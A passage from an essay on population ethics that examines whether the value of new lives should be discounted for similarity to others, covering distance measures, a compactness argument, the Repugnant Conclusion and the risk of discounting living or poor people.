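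The machine would then look for the easiest change that made a life different enough to count as a new kind, so the result would depend heavily on how the distance between lives was measured. Under a measure that added up every second of slightly altered colour, a lifelong tint might count as a larger change than a new career. The machine would then alter the colours Alice sees instead of giving her something new to do.

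Forethought's draft suggests that the distance should reflect only "variety worth having". Designers could then decide that a shade of red counts for very little. But Kent's continuity principle needs a distance that doesn't depend on value.

### Similarity among living people

Any discount for similarity could also affect people who are alive now. Kent points out that it would then be logically possible for a group of living people to be worth less than a random group of the same size because its members are so alike. He quotes "Little Boxes", a song about doctors, lawyers and executives who all "look just the same". He likes the song, but advises anyone who would happily discount such people to consider which other groups the same reasoning might discount, including their own.

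The danger would disappear if living people were in effect infinitely far apart, as he suggests. He hopes that someone will find axioms to justify this but supplies none. He is less confident that it holds for other animals, and asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's in similar surroundings.

He also argues that similarity between lives can't be ignored once a population is large enough. Suppose the space of possible lives is compact. If the space has a distance, a finite number of regions can then cover it, however small the regions are. If there are more people than regions, at least two people's lives must fall in the same region. So for any distance, however small, a large enough population must contain two lives closer together than that.

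The argument might require an enormous population. Suppose lives can differ in 50 independent ways, each divided into ten ranges. That gives 10⁵⁰ regions, and the argument guarantees that two people share one only if there are more people than regions. If lives were scattered at random, a shared region would become likely at around 10²⁵ people, still far more than the eight billion alive today. Real lives are not scattered at random, and two people in the same town and trade may be more alike than this calculation suggests. Kent accepts that the necessary population might be larger than the universe could hold, or that compactness might be the wrong model. His argument also guarantees only one close pair, which would hardly affect the value of the whole population.

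Lives that look dull from outside are at greater risk of being discounted. Kent suggests that a discount might help to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Lives barely worth living might be so similarly drab that more of them would add little value. Forethought's draft uses a related idea, a limit on the combined value of all barely good experiences. Someone could misuse this reasoning to discount poor people, whose lives may seem alike to those who know little about them.

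Kahane thinks his Identicals have the same moral status and rights as anyone else, so if it is wrong to push one of us in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, it is equally wrong to push an Identical. One can therefore discount the value a new life adds and still give every existing person full rights.

Rights do not settle who should get help when there isn't enough for everyone. Forethought's draft says that if the theory counted whole lives, it would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even if the latter were worse off and would gain more. This is a major reason the draft prefers to count experiences. A reader also worried that the theory would direct extra resources to a rare tycoon instead of sharing them among a billion people with similar lives. MacAskill replies that making someone better off adds no variety unless it also changes what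 their life is like, but he accepts that a more varied distribution can be better even if it is less equal.

A gentle enough discount would protect living people whatever distance the designers chose. Forethought's draft considers a curve on which it takes more than 10³⁶ copies to get past half the maximum value. Even if everyone alive today were identical, their combined value would fall by less than a billionth of a billionth. But a machine following the same rule could run Alice's life about 10³⁶ times before her copies lost even half their combined value, and Kent wanted to prevent machines from filling the universe with one life.
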